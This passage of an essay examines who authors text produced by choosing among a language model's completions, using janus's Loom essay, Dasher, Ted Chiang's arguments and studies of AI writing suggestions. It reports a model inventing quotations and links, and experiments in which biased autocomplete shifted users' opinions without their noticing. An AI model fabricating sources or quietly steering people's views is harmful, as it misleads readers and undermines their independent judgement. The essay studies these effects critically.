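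The picture also assumes that the person makes the choice at the critical points. janus usually chose about once a paragraph, and everything in between came from sampling. If the argument turned in the middle of a paragraph that janus kept, and none of the other completions offered a better turn, then the turn came from the model and chance, and janus accepted it.

### Dasher, a way of writing by selection

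People were writing by selection long before GPT-3. *Dasher* (Ward, Blackwell and MacKay, 2000) describes a program for people who can't use an ordinary keyboard, who instead enter text by steering with a mouse, a touchscreen or their eyes. Users reached up to 34 words a minute, compared with 40 to 60 for ordinary ten-finger typing.

In *Dasher* (2004), MacKay asks readers to imagine a library that contains every possible book, arranged alphabetically on one shelf. To write "hello", the user points at the section for books beginning with h, and the display zooms in on it. Inside are sections such as ha, hb and hc, and the user steers into he, then hel, until the whole word is written. Pointing further to one side speeds up the zoom, and pointing the other way zooms back out to undo a mistake.

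A language model sets each letter's share of the shelf. The shares multiply from letter to letter, as token probabilities do in a completion. In an invented example, the five letters of "hello" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.002, so the user has to magnify the shelf 500 times to reach the word. If the 26 letters and the space all had equal shares, the figure would be more than 14 million. Good predictions make likely text quick to write, and a single gesture often selects several letters.

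The prediction saves a lot of work. MacKay estimates that each keystroke on a 64-character keyboard can convey six times as much information as a character of English text contains, and Dasher removes much of that waste. In Ward and MacKay's later eyetracker test, reported in *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction* (2002), users wrote up to 25 words a minute after an hour's practice, compared with 15 on an on-screen keyboard, where the error rate was about five times as high.

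A paralysed person who writes a letter to a friend with Dasher types nothing. They select every character from a display laid out by a language model, which makes some sentences much easier to write than others. The person is still plainly the author. As MacKay puts it, "What is written is determined by where the user goes." Dasher is therefore a counterexample to the simple objection that someone who only selects can't be an author.

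The user's claim to authorship doesn't depend on Dasher's language model being weak, though it is. MacKay calls it "embarrassingly crude", since it only counts how often groups of up to six letters occur and doesn't represent words. With a far better model, the text would still be the user's, because the model would give the sentence the user intended a larger share of the screen and let the user reach it sooner.

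The comparison with janus fails in other ways. Dasher's users choose every letter, whereas someone who keeps one of five paragraphs chooses only among those five. Dasher's users can also write any possible text, though an unusual sentence takes longer. A Loom user who relies on selection alone can keep only what the model produces, and no one can generate enough completions to make a particular unusual paragraph likely to appear.

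Dasher's users also know what they want to write before they start. In the tests, they took dictation from Jane Austen's *Emma*. The researchers had first trained the program on other parts of the novel, MacKay writes in *Dictation experiments*. Errors were easy to define because the correct text already existed. janus had no text of *Language Ex Machina* to check the completions against, and could count a surprising passage as a success.

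The dictation tests also limit what we can conclude from Dasher. Participants took dictation from *Emma*, choosing every letter and controlling the result almost perfectly, but nobody would call them its authors. Even complete control over the words doesn't make someone an author if the content came from elsewhere. The paralysed letter writer is an author because they had the letter in mind before it appeared on the screen.

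janus stands somewhere between these cases. Loom can be used almost like Dasher, since it lets a user replace any token with one of its alternatives, and a patient person could write a planned sentence that way. A careless Dasher user, meanwhile, might begin with a vague intention and accept whatever phrase looks largest. janus had less of the wording in mind than the letter writer does, and a stronger claim to the ideas than someone copying out Austen. How much stronger depends on how definite the destination was before the model began to fill it in.

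## The case that the model wrote the text and the person only picked

Some readers of *Language Ex Machina* thought janus had nothing to take credit for. "Curated babble is still babble," one wrote under the essay. On this view, choosing adds no words. If a model produces only nonsense, a person who picks the most appealing outputs still ends up with a page of nonsense that the model wrote.

### The argument over babble

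On LessWrong, "babble" refers to part of a model of thinking. *More Babble* describes thinking as two separate processes, Babble and Prune. Babble uses a loose standard to generate far more possibilities than needed, and Prune then uses a strict one to keep the best, or one that is good enough. If people think this way, pruning is half of ordinary thought. Another commenter pointed out that "curate" is nearly a synonym for "prune".

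One of the essay's critics answered three years later that pruning works only if there is something in the babble to find. That is correct as a general rule, but the critic's further claim that the babble behind this essay contained nothing is a judgement on a single essay, and other readers disagreed with it.

The critics' best evidence is the fabricated material that the person left in when choosing among the model's outputs. A user called Richard_Kennaway objected that the essay "is not real", since its links and a quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman were fake. After noticing this, Kennaway saw no reason to believe anything else in it, such as the claim that the ancient Greeks trained a goose to peck at number tokens in the right order. Kennaway found the essay no more meaningful than a Rorschach inkblot, in which people see whatever they are inclined to see.

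janus had defended the essay by its effect on people. Several had called it one of the most profound things they had ever read, and janus didn't think nonsense could do that to several intelligent readers. Kennaway's reply was to point to the history of crazy things that intelligent people have believed. janus had also said that the essay needs a very receptive reader, because anyone who refuses it the benefit of the doubt will lose the thread. That is true of some difficult writing. But a receptive reader is also the kind who finds meaning in an inkblot, so this defence makes the essay's meaning very hard to test.

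Other readers were more specific. MSRayne had written similarly strange things without GPT-3, and found the state of mind behind the essay easy to understand. The admirer who credited a human with most of its art also took away concepts for thinking about language, and liked "quantum poetry" best. Taking away concepts is better evidence than calling the essay profound, because a concept that someone keeps using has proved useful outside the essay.

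### Bad writing and unwritten writing

"Curated babble is still babble" combines two complaints, that the text is bad and that janus didn't author it. These are separate, because a person can write every word of a dull memoir, or press a button and receive a perfect sonnet they didn't write. The fake quotations are good evidence that the essay is unreliable, but little evidence of who its author is.

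If anything, the inventions make janus look more responsible for the text. janus's introduction warned that most of the links led nowhere and asked readers to accept on janus's authority that everything was there for a reason, so the inventions weren't left in by accident. Kennaway did not accept that authority and complained that such falsehoods were "poisoning the web", which is a complaint about what a person has done. Somebody who vouches for a text and knowingly leaves falsehoods in it has taken on one of an author's responsibilities, though a publisher can do the same without having written anything.

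Invented quotations show a limit on what selection can achieve. A person can keep rejecting them, but will get a genuine quotation only if the model happens to produce one, and must then look it up to know that it is genuine. The practical solution is to edit the text, either by deleting the quotation or by typing in a real one.

Two shorter comments are more relevant to authorship. One reader, who knew janus's other work, saw that this essay "clearly didn't match it" and was relieved to learn that a model had generated the essay. Another thought it sounded like academics and philosophers, and asked whether the style was deliberate or came from the machine. When people say that someone wrote a text, much of what they mean is that it has that person's voice, and this essay didn't have janus's. janus claimed the content, so the comments don't refute that claim, but it covers less than authorship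 usually does.

Kennaway also considered asking janus for a commentary on the text but saw no point, suspecting that the model would write that too. The suspicion may be unfair, but readers do expect an author to be able to say what a sentence was supposed to mean. A base model has no settled meaning to report, so readers of this essay would have to ask janus. janus could explain "quantum poetics", for example, but that idea had been new to janus as a claim about physics, so janus was explaining it much as a good reader would.

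### How many decisions a text contains

*The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* (Kreminski, 2024) makes an argument about authorship that doesn't depend on the quality of the text. People who write for others mostly want to convey information, feelings or ideas, and Kreminski calls this expressive intent. Writers put this intent into a text by making decisions, including which words to use. A novelist also decides on the characters' names, the setting, and how much action to include, and an essayist decides what to argue, which evidence to use, and where to put it.

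By Kreminski's count, a piece of 1,500 words results from at least 1,500 decisions. Grammar dictates some words, which lowers the figure a little, but decisions about plot or argument usually raise it by much more. In the past, nobody could make a text longer without deciding which words to add, so longer texts took more decisions. Kreminski allows a few exceptions, such as quotations and the mechanical methods of the Oulipo, a literary movement whose members wrote by formal rules.

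Someone using a writing tool based on a language model can type a one-sentence instruction and receive a complete story, in which the model has settled everything the sentence left open. The intent behind one sentence then has to cover several pages. Kreminski calls this the "dearth of the author". The writer is still present, but may feel barely so. The dearth gets worse the less a tool requires someone to write and the more text it returns.

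Kreminski uses this to explain several findings about AI writing tools. People who use the same tool may write more similar texts than they would without it, as you would expect if the tool makes similar decisions for all of them. They also tend to feel little ownership of the result. Inexperienced writers probably suffer most, because they may treat the machine as an authority, while experienced writers notice clichés and often reject its suggestions. janus felt strong ownership and rejected most of what the model produced, and so seems much more like the experienced writers.

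Kreminski also describes some methods as rich in intent, such as those of users who consider and discard dozens of outputs before they accept one. These users are puzzled when critics call AI work "soulless". Kreminski's explanation is that most people have mainly seen the output that is easiest to make, which really does contain little intent. They can't see how much work went into the rest, because a finished piece is the same length however many alternatives its maker discarded.

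Steering by selection is one of the laborious methods, but it involves few decisions for the work it takes. Suppose someone makes a 1,500-word piece from 100-word paragraphs, and for each paragraph chooses one of five completions and a place to cut it. That is 30 decisions, or one for every 50 words. By Kreminski's count, a 30-word instruction also contains about 30 decisions. By this measure, the person who read five versions of every paragraph contributed no more than someone who typed a two-sentence instruction.

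This result suggests that counting decisions is too crude. The selector has read every word of the finished piece and 6,000 words of rejected alternatives, whereas the person who typed the instruction hadn't seen the text it would produce. Choosing one completion from a hundred also determines more than choosing one from two, and a simple count misses that difference, though a measure in bits captures it. And someone who chooses and cuts after every 20-word sentence makes about 150 decisions over the same length. So Kreminski's argument doesn't settle in general whether a selector is an author. It applies strongly to a person who keeps whole pages and much less strongly to one who chooses carefully at each sentence.

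Kees and janus would probably dispute the figure of 1,500 as well, since they attribute most of what anyone writes to grammar and habit. On their view, ordinary authors make far fewer real decisions than Kreminski supposes. But the habits in an ordinary letter come from the writer's own upbringing, reading and temper, which is why a friend can often recognize an unsigned letter. The habits in the text between janus's choices came from the model's training data. The reader who saw that the essay didn't match janus's other work had noticed this difference.

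Kreminski thinks that software could also do the opposite and produce an "abundance of the author", in which the writer considers every word more carefully than they could have alone. A tool might do this by drawing out ideas that the writer hasn't yet expressed and making them more precise. Loom can work a little like this, since comparing five versions of a thought is a good way to find out what one thinks. Whether it leads to abundance depends on whether the writer reads all five and then writes a sixth, making many decisions about its words, or keeps the best of the five and accepts the model's wording.

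### Art as many choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also bases authorship on decisions, but he is less willing to make exceptions. In an essay for *The New Yorker* in August 2024, he argued that AI isn't going to make art. He told Michigan Public that the premise of generative AI is that the user makes very little effort and gets a high-quality output (*Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas*, 2024). Interviewed by Erickson for *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), he called art a concentrated form of intention and said generative AI dilutes that intention by turning small inputs into big outputs. Chiang thinks people need to have thought about every sentence to feel that they have done good work.

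Chiang imagines a kiosk with a vast library behind it. A customer types in the rough plot of a book, and a librarian finds the closest match on the shelves, changes the names, and hands over the text. Chiang says the customer is a plagiarist, not the author, even if every book is out of copyright. In his view, having an idea for a book doesn't make someone its author, just as having the idea of a flying car doesn't make someone its inventor.

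The customer makes only one request, so the analogy must change to fit janus. Suppose the librarian brings five pages from five different books, and the customer keeps one. The librarian then brings five pages that could follow it, and they repeat this until they have a whole book. No such book was in the library before, and another customer would have ended up with a different one. The charge of plagiarism is now much weaker, since the customer hasn't claimed any one writer's book. But the customer still hasn't written a sentence, and anyone who calls them the author has to argue that choosing the pages was enough.

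Chiang's example of Philip K. Dick shows more clearly what he thinks would be enough. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* with the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, throwing coins whenever he had to decide what happened next and letting the matching passage determine it. Chiang finds this acceptable because Dick was using the I Ching to prompt himself to write. Dick left events to chance but wrote the sentences himself, whereas janus left the sentences to the model and chose which events and ideas to keep. If deciding what happens made someone an author, janus would have a better claim to authorship than Dick.

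Chiang ranks them the other way because he thinks a writer's work is in the sentences. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he says that sentences are the writer's medium and that he can't picture a technology that would give anyone greater control over them. This may be his real disagreement with janus. Chiang could accept that the content is janus's and still say that janus wasn't the author.

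Chiang also sets two requirements for a tool to be useful to artists. It needs enough degrees of freedom, or separate ways to vary the result. A pilot's yoke has to do more than a steering wheel because an aircraft can move in more ways than a car. A short text prompt does too little to control an image in detail. The tool also has to be predictable, so that a practised user knows roughly what each operation will do. Loom does fairly well on the first requirement, since a thousand successive choices can vary a text in far more ways than one instruction can. It does badly on the second, because janus couldn't predict what the next five completions would contain and could only judge them when they arrived.

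### Bennett Miller's 100,000 images

Chiang brought up a difficult case for his own argument, the film director Bennett Miller. Miller, who made *Capote* and *Moneyball*, had early access to DALL-E, OpenAI's program for generating images from text, and showed prints of the images at the Gagosian gallery. In a passage that Boucher quotes in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, Chiang says Miller wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise its images repeatedly, and generated more than 100,000 of them to arrive at the 20 in the exhibition.

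Published totals for Miller's images differ. Business Insider's *'Moneyball' director Bennett Miller's AI art is on display now at Gagosian* (2023) gave more than 20,000 at the time of his New York show. Jebb (2025), in *By 'giving space' to generative AI*, gave over 100,000 for a later show in Paris. Miller had been working with the program for three years by then, so both totals could be right. He was very selective by either count. Twenty images out of 100,000 is one in 5,000. If Chiang's 20 were the ones in the New York show, the smaller total may be the right one, which would make it one in 1,000.

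Boucher thinks this example discredits the argument it was meant to support, because Miller's process involved "an awful lot of" choices. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (Wong, 2024), a reply published in *The Atlantic* within a week of Chiang's essay, also argues that AI art is real, though not revolutionary. Wong sympathizes with artists' outrage at companies that built their programs on stolen work, but thinks the artists' arguments don't always make sense.

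Boucher's reply works against the claim that no one could make art with these programs, but less well against Chiang's complaint about small inputs, because Miller's input was enormous. Miller looks like an artist by Chiang's own standard of making many choices. This helps janus's case, since janus's longest branch took roughly a thousand choices, and it is hard to accept Miller's labour as artistic while dismissing janus's as mere picking.

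But Miller did more than pick. He told Artnet News in *'Layers Upon Layers of Fiction'* (2023) that the work began as a "guessing game type search" and became a process in which he could endlessly manipulate the program's outputs. Someone who writes detailed prompts and asks for revisions is giving instructions as well as selecting, so we can't infer from the number of images he discarded what selection alone would have achieved.

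Miller also didn't want complete control. He told Jebb that forcing the program to follow a description as literally as possible amounts to "strangling the medium". He compared his role to that of a film director, who has to maintain the vision but wants the actors and designers to surprise him. Jebb also describes the London artist David Sheldrick, who made images by blending pairs of old slides with an AI model. The results were very repetitive when Sheldrick chose the pairs, but became much more interesting when the computer chose slides at random. A striking image or paragraph therefore isn't evidence that someone chose its ingredients carefully.

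Chiang has another argument that doesn't depend on how many images Miller rejected. He thinks a person couldn't feel rapture at every picture from a machine that makes a new one whenever they press a button, because knowing there is always another would make each one seem disposable. A museum can have a much stronger effect, partly because its visitors know they are seeing an exceptional sample of what people have created.

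A museum's curators, though, also chose its paintings from a far larger number, and visitors benefit from their judgement without mistaking them for the painters. Someone who says that janus only picked can make the same distinction between picking and writing, and still admit that the picking was skilled, laborious and largely responsible for the quality of the result.

The comparison overlooks the effect of janus's choices on later text. A curator who hangs one painting and rejects another changes neither, but when janus kept a passage, the model generated the next one from it. A closer parallel would be a curator who stood beside a painter for a year, choosing every few minutes between five versions of the next brushstroke. It is much harder to say that this curator had no part in making the painting.

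### The interview that seemed too coherent

For Chiang, the value of a work depends partly on what people know about how it was made. For some LessWrong readers, this was true of a mock interview. A user called lsusr typed questions to a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and GPT-3 generated the answers. In the comments, lsusr explained that no one had written the simulated Yudkowsky's answers, but that GPT-3 had often produced several answers to a question and lsusr had kept the best.

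One reader felt misled because the interview had seemed far more cogent than they thought GPT-3 could manage, and a person had in fact hidden one of the model's worst defects, its inability to stay coherent for long. Another reader had also been led to think that GPT-3 was much more advanced than it was. In that reader's experience, GPT-3 could write that the earth had blown up and, in the next sentence, have a character land on it.

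Not everyone thought lsusr should have included a notice. One commenter assumed that all published GPT-3 text was cherry-picked unless its author said otherwise, but admitted that many people didn't know about the practice. Another suggested measuring, in bits, how much selection had gone into such a text. janus put a hidden note at the top of *Language Ex Machina* that explained the method. Readers who wanted to know what they were reading could open it before or after the essay, although some of them guessed without it.

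The readers who felt misled had credited the model with coherence that lsusr helped supply. This is a problem for the claim that the model wrote the text and the person only picked. If picking can hide a model's worst defect so well that readers overestimate the model, the person has contributed something the model couldn't reliably provide.

Ten unselected answers, five to each of two prompts, appeared in the comments and give some idea of the size of that contribution. The first prompt welcomed the simulated Yudkowsky to the interview. In one answer he replied, "I am a simulation of me, yes", and in another he said he was busy but used to it. Any of the five would have been usable, and the model would have written the jokes whichever one lsusr kept. The second prompt was a longer remark about the rationality movement, and the answers to it varied much more in quality. One was just "Yes."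 In another, he said that a grand unified theory of rationality was both correct and useless, gave a circular reason, and then recommended Yudkowsky's book. A third drifted into a story about notecards. With answers like these, lsusr's choice would have determined whether the simulated Yudkowsky made sense.

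## The case that authorship is shared

janus named two authors for *Language Ex Machina*. The preface credits code-davinci-002 with writing the essay and quotes a passage "in the author's own words", so there the author is the model. In the comments, janus claimed most of the content. These statements conflict only if one author must have done everything. Someone who thinks authorship is shared can accept both, because the model could have written the sentences while janus was responsible for what they say.

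### Four parts of authorship

An author's work ordinarily includes choosing the words, supplying the ideas, deciding when the text is finished, and answering for whether it is true. One person usually does all of these, so we rarely need to distinguish them, but steering a language model by choosing among its outputs separates them.

The model wrote almost all of the wording of *Language Ex Machina*. janus influenced it by rejecting some completions and cutting others short, but rejecting a clumsy sentence doesn't count as writing its replacement.

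The ideas came from both janus and the model, but it is hard to establish how much each contributed. janus typed the heading and recognized many of the ideas as old ones, but some may have come from the training data, and "quantum poetics" was new to janus as a claim about physics. It is much easier to tell whose ideas they are when a person states them first. In Scientific American's *The ghost in the machine* (2026), an editor describes dictating some rambling thoughts, which an AI then arranged into a letter to readers that includes the line "It provided the form; I provided the soul." A recording of the dictation would show which ideas were the editor's. janus published no such record from before the model generated the essay.

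janus alone decided that the essay was finished. A base model can generate something that looks like an ending, and this essay closes with a section headed "Epilogue", but a user can always ask for more text after it. The stopping point mattered. If janus had stopped before the prose became wild, readers would have had a fairly orderly essay about language and prediction.

Of the parts of authorship, janus seems least eager to accept responsibility for the essay's truth. In the preface, janus credits the model, as "the author", with the passage warning that "the statements made are not necessarily true". But nobody can sue a model or make it print a correction, so the responsibility falls on janus, who vouched for the essay.

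### Answering for a text

Some people think that responsibility matters more than the other parts of authorship. When the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg used AI while writing his autobiography, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, concluded that he had not written the book himself. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, rejects the assumption that the more a machine does, the less the person is an author. Bjerre draws on the French theorists Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault to argue that an author is the person who can answer for a text, even if much of it came from elsewhere. On this view, AI does harm only when people lose the ability to understand, evaluate and redirect the work.

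janus evaluated every passage before keeping it and could redirect the essay at any point. Whether janus understood all of it is less clear, since janus could explain some passages only as a careful reader would.

Bjerre supports the argument with a 2026 randomized trial of 70 clinicians. Their diagnostic accuracy rose from 75 to 82 percent when they got a second opinion from AI, and they remained responsible for the diagnosis. This is good evidence that people can use a machine's judgement without giving up their own, but it is weaker evidence about authorship, since we don't usually care who authored a diagnosis as long as it's correct.

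Answerability also seems too broad as a definition of authorship. A newspaper answers in court for an article its reporter wrote, and a politician answers for a speechwriter's jokes. Bjerre could reply that an author must also have been able to redirect the text during the writing. That requirement would exclude most publishers and include janus, but it would also include a strict editor, whom few people would call the author.

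Mathematicians had a more practical version of this dispute in 2026. The technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model had solved, lists "OpenAI" as its only author, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, affirms that authorship is human. It advises mathematicians to keep personal responsibility for their results and not to credit AI systems as authors, The Next Web reports. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends this as a political statement rather than a logical consequence of a universal concept of an author.

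Most publishers also exclude AI tools as authors, arguing that a tool cannot take responsibility. But people may not be able to take it either. The bioethicist David Resnik argues that nobody can take moral responsibility for something they don't understand, according to Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে* (in English, "Who owns a research paper written with AI's help?"). Prothom Alo also reports that OpenAI had published hundreds of papers on mathematical problems with an AI as the sole author, and that several mathematicians couldn't understand many of the proofs. Another bioethicist, Brian Earp, suggests naming a human "certifying author" who checks and confirms the result. That person could take responsibility for a proof without having contributed any of its ideas. *Language Ex Machina* would be harder to certify than a proof, because there is no agreed way to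 check it.

### Influence in both directions

Kees and janus assigned the goals to the person and the continuations to the model. The best argument for shared authorship is that this division no longer holds if the continuations change the person's goals.

janus reports a good deal of this kind of influence. Apart from expecting the purpose of a text to change along the way, janus found that questions and revelations from the generated stories filled janus's mind even away from the computer. There was also a running joke with a collaborator. Whenever the collaborator suggested an idea, janus would answer that GPT had already suggested it days, weeks or months before, and janus says this was basically true. So some of the ideas that janus later recognized in completions, and counted as janus's own, may have come from earlier completions.

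In the invented lighthouse story, a completion introduces a lamp that the person had never thought of. Suppose they like the lamp so much that they spend the next fifty choices building a story around it. Each of those choices is theirs, and a log of the session would show steady, purposeful steering. But they got their aim from a completion, which we overlook if we credit them with the story because they supplied its aim.

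A good objection is that writers often get their aims from outside. A novelist may abandon a plan after reading about a shipwreck in the newspaper, and the reporter doesn't become a co-author. But the reporter wasn't writing for the novel. The model generated the lamp as a continuation of this particular story, at the point where the person used it, which is much closer to what a human co-writer does.

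The influence is also unequal. janus's choices affected the model only through the text, so deleting the text removes their effect. The model's effects on janus lasted for months.

One commenter on *Cyborgism* worried that a person who enters such a partnership without understanding it might end up anywhere from in control to controlled by the machine part. Another replied that the failure would look more like a set of goals that neither part had to begin with, rather than a point between those two outcomes.

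A simulated character's goal could shape a story even if neither the person nor the model had that goal. Suppose a character tries to escape from the story. The model predicts that such a character will keep trying, and the person keeps the escape attempts because they are the most exciting completions. After a hundred pages, escape is the story's main theme, though the person never set out to write about it and the model has no wishes. The person could have rejected any of these completions and is still responsible for the story, but it would be misleading to say that the person and the model shared an aim.

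Another commenter described feeling no barrier between their thoughts and the generated text, and warned that people in this state can be hurt by what characters say. janus had experienced this state too, and had designed interfaces to bring it about. But janus found that seeing several completions side by side made each one less affecting, because it was obvious that the model could just as easily have produced something else. If janus is right, a Loom user should be harder to influence than someone who sees one suggestion at a time.

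### Experiments on suggestions and opinions

Researchers have measured this influence in people using the more common kind of writing tool, which suggests text at the cursor. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which followed a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

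A separate group of 500 judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Yet on average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and accepted only 11.5 percent whole. People in a hurry were affected more, but the difference remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

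Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Few people noticed that the model's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 30 percent of those who disagreed with the model recognized this, and 10 percent of those who agreed with it.

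Newer and larger studies found the same effect. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the model's position, and most were unaware of it. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift.

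Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased autocomplete shifted people's opinions by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and that opinions shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Someone who steers a model by keeping one paragraph in five also reads four that never appear in the finished text. Those four could change what the person thinks, and so what they choose next. Rejected completions may therefore contribute to the text without leaving any trace for a reader to find.

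janus also worked with longer passages than a typical autocomplete tool offers. Earlier research had found that long, paragraph-level suggestions influence people's opinions more, as *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) notes, and janus usually chose among completions of about that length.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked at how the influence happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session so that the writer could explain their thinking at each point. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of writing, and left less room for coming up with ideas. Writers often saw a suggestion before they had worked out what they thought, and then developed the idea it contained.

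Bhat and colleagues found in the logs that the topics people saw in suggestions strongly predicted the topics of their finished essays, even after accounting for text that people accepted directly. This result alone doesn't prove that the suggestions supplied the topics, because the model continues what a writer has already typed, and someone who is about to discuss bullying may well receive a suggestion about bullying. But the interviews make influence the more likely explanation for at least some of the overlap.

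Bhat and colleagues call this way of working "reactive writing", in which the writer evaluates suggestions first and follows where they lead. This closely describes what janus does. The main difference is that their participants slipped into it without noticing, whereas janus adopted it deliberately and thought about it constantly. That awareness may have protected janus somewhat, though the warnings in the *Science Advances* study failed, which is a reason for doubt.

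The size of the effect on janus is much harder to estimate. The researchers set up the assistants in these experiments to push consistently towards one side. A base model without a hidden instruction produces completions that pull in several directions, so some of their influence should cancel out, but not all of it, because the model leans towards whatever is common in its training data and in the text so far. None of these experiments had people choose among many completions side by side, so janus's claim that this weakens the influence remains untested.

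### Feeling like the author

The participants in Bhat and colleagues' study didn't notice the AI's influence. They felt in full control because in principle they could always edit the final text. This complicates the earlier finding by Ocampo and colleagues that people with a text editor were less inclined to say the AI had done most of the work. A text editor may keep people involved, but it may also let them feel more in control than they are.

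People's sense of authorship also depends partly on the design of the writing tool. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of writing with a model on a phone, one with a list of suggestions and one in which the model generated text continuously. The design affected the length of the texts, their wording, and how far people regarded themselves as the authors. Some of the difference in perceived authorship may be accurate, because a list gives a person different opportunities to intervene than a stream of text does.

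*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) is named for a pattern in its two studies, which had 30 and 96 participants. People didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI had generated for them, but they refrained from publicly naming the AI as its author. Personalizing the text made no difference to this. Participants were more willing to attribute ownership to a ghostwriter they believed was human than to an AI, but they gave similar excuses for not crediting either. Their sense of ownership grew when they had more influence over the text.

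janus did nearly the opposite. janus publicly credited the model with writing the essay, and felt a strong claim to its content. The strength of that feeling is what we would expect from someone who had made so many choices, if influence increases the sense of ownership. It is also what we would expect from someone whom the model had influenced without their noticing. One commenter on *Cyborgism* reported feeling "most completely myself" when intertwining thoughts with an AI's in AI Dungeon. There is no reason to doubt that, but the feeling can't tell us which of the thoughts came from the commenter.

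### Whether "shared" explains anything

Everyone in this dispute agrees that *Language Ex Machina* needed both janus and a model. If "shared" means only that, calling the authorship shared renames the disagreement without resolving it.

If authorship is divided into parts, the people who disagreed could all be right. Readers who missed janus's voice were talking about the wording, janus was talking about the ideas, and Kennaway, who objected to the fake quotations, was mostly talking about truth. The division also explains why counting words and counting choices give such different answers, since counting words measures wording and counting choices is closer to measuring direction.

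It doesn't provide percentages, and for the ideas there may be none to find. Asking how much of the essay's content is due to janus and how much to the model is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A room three metres by four has an area of twelve square metres, but no particular number of them is due to the width. We can still see how the area changes when the width changes and the length stays the same. Similarly, to test whether authorship is shared, several people could steer one model from the same heading, and one person could steer several models. If the ideas changed with the person and the prose style changed with the model, the division above would be roughly correct. If both changed mainly with the model, janus's share would be much smaller than janus believes.

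A different problem with the argument from influence is that it would make too many people authors. If shaping the ideas is enough for a share of authorship, the physicist Seth Lloyd may deserve one, because the idea behind "quantum poetics" had already appeared in his book. So may the millions of people whose writing trained the model. Few supporters of shared authorship want a list that long. Bjerre's test avoids this problem by counting only those who can answer for the text, but that leaves janus as the only author.

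Anyone who calls authorship shared probably has to say each time what each party contributed. janus's preface comes fairly close to doing this. In it, janus credits the model with the writing, takes credit for the curation and occasional small edits, and explains that the curation was meant to reach certain concepts. But janus doesn't say there whose ideas most of the finished essay contains, and claimed them only later, in the comments.

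## How much control a choice among samples gives

The rarer an idea was among the model's completions, the more completions janus would probably have had to read to put it into *Language Ex Machina* by choosing. Probability theory relates the idea's rarity to the number of completions read, and also gives an upper limit on how much a single choice can determine, however good the chooser's taste.

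### Surprisal and bits of selection

The surprisal of a text measures how improbable it is under a model. If the text has probability p,

surprisal = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. Something with even odds has a surprisal of one bit, something with a chance of one in four has two bits, and something with a chance of one in a thousand has about ten. When "The door opened and in walked a" continued with "man" (probability 0.6), the surprisal was 0.7 bits. "Horse" (0.1) had 3.3. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a paragraph is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

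A person's choice can be measured in the same unit, as bits of selection. Picking one of two equally likely options supplies one bit, and picking one of N supplies log₂ N bits. A choice among five supplies 2.3 bits and a choice among a hundred supplies 6.6, so reading twenty times as many completions gives less than three times as many bits.

The figure log₂ N is also an upper limit. No way of choosing among N completions can make a particular text more than N times as likely as before. The person can keep the text only if it appears among the N, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draw.

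### How many completions a feature takes

Suppose a feature, such as the ghost turning out to be kind, appears in a fraction p of completions, and the person keeps drawing until they get it. Call the average number of draws E. The first draw always happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the person is back where they started, so

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

A feature that appears in 5 percent of completions takes 20 draws on average to find. If a feature has probability p, keeping only the completions that have it multiplies the probability of each by 1/p, because their probabilities must now sum to 1. The choice therefore amounts to −log₂ p bits, the surprisal of the feature. For a 5 percent feature, that is 4.3 bits.

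If the person decides beforehand to draw N completions, the chance that all of them lack the feature is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of getting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a feature appears in 5 percent of completions, the chance that at least one completion has it is 23 percent with five completions, 64 percent with 20, and 99 percent with a hundred. It takes 20 completions on average to get the feature once, but someone who stops at 20 will go without it more than a third of the time. To be 95 percent sure of getting it, they'd need 59.

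Since janus usually needed fewer than five completions to find an acceptable one, at least one in five must typically have been acceptable. Each choice therefore usually gave no more than about 2.3 bits of control.

### Choosing the best of n

People don't always have a yes-or-no feature in mind. Often they draw n completions and keep the one they like most, which researchers call best-of-n. The usual measure of its effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each text that the procedure produces, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the procedure made it, then average over those texts. The standard formula is

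divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

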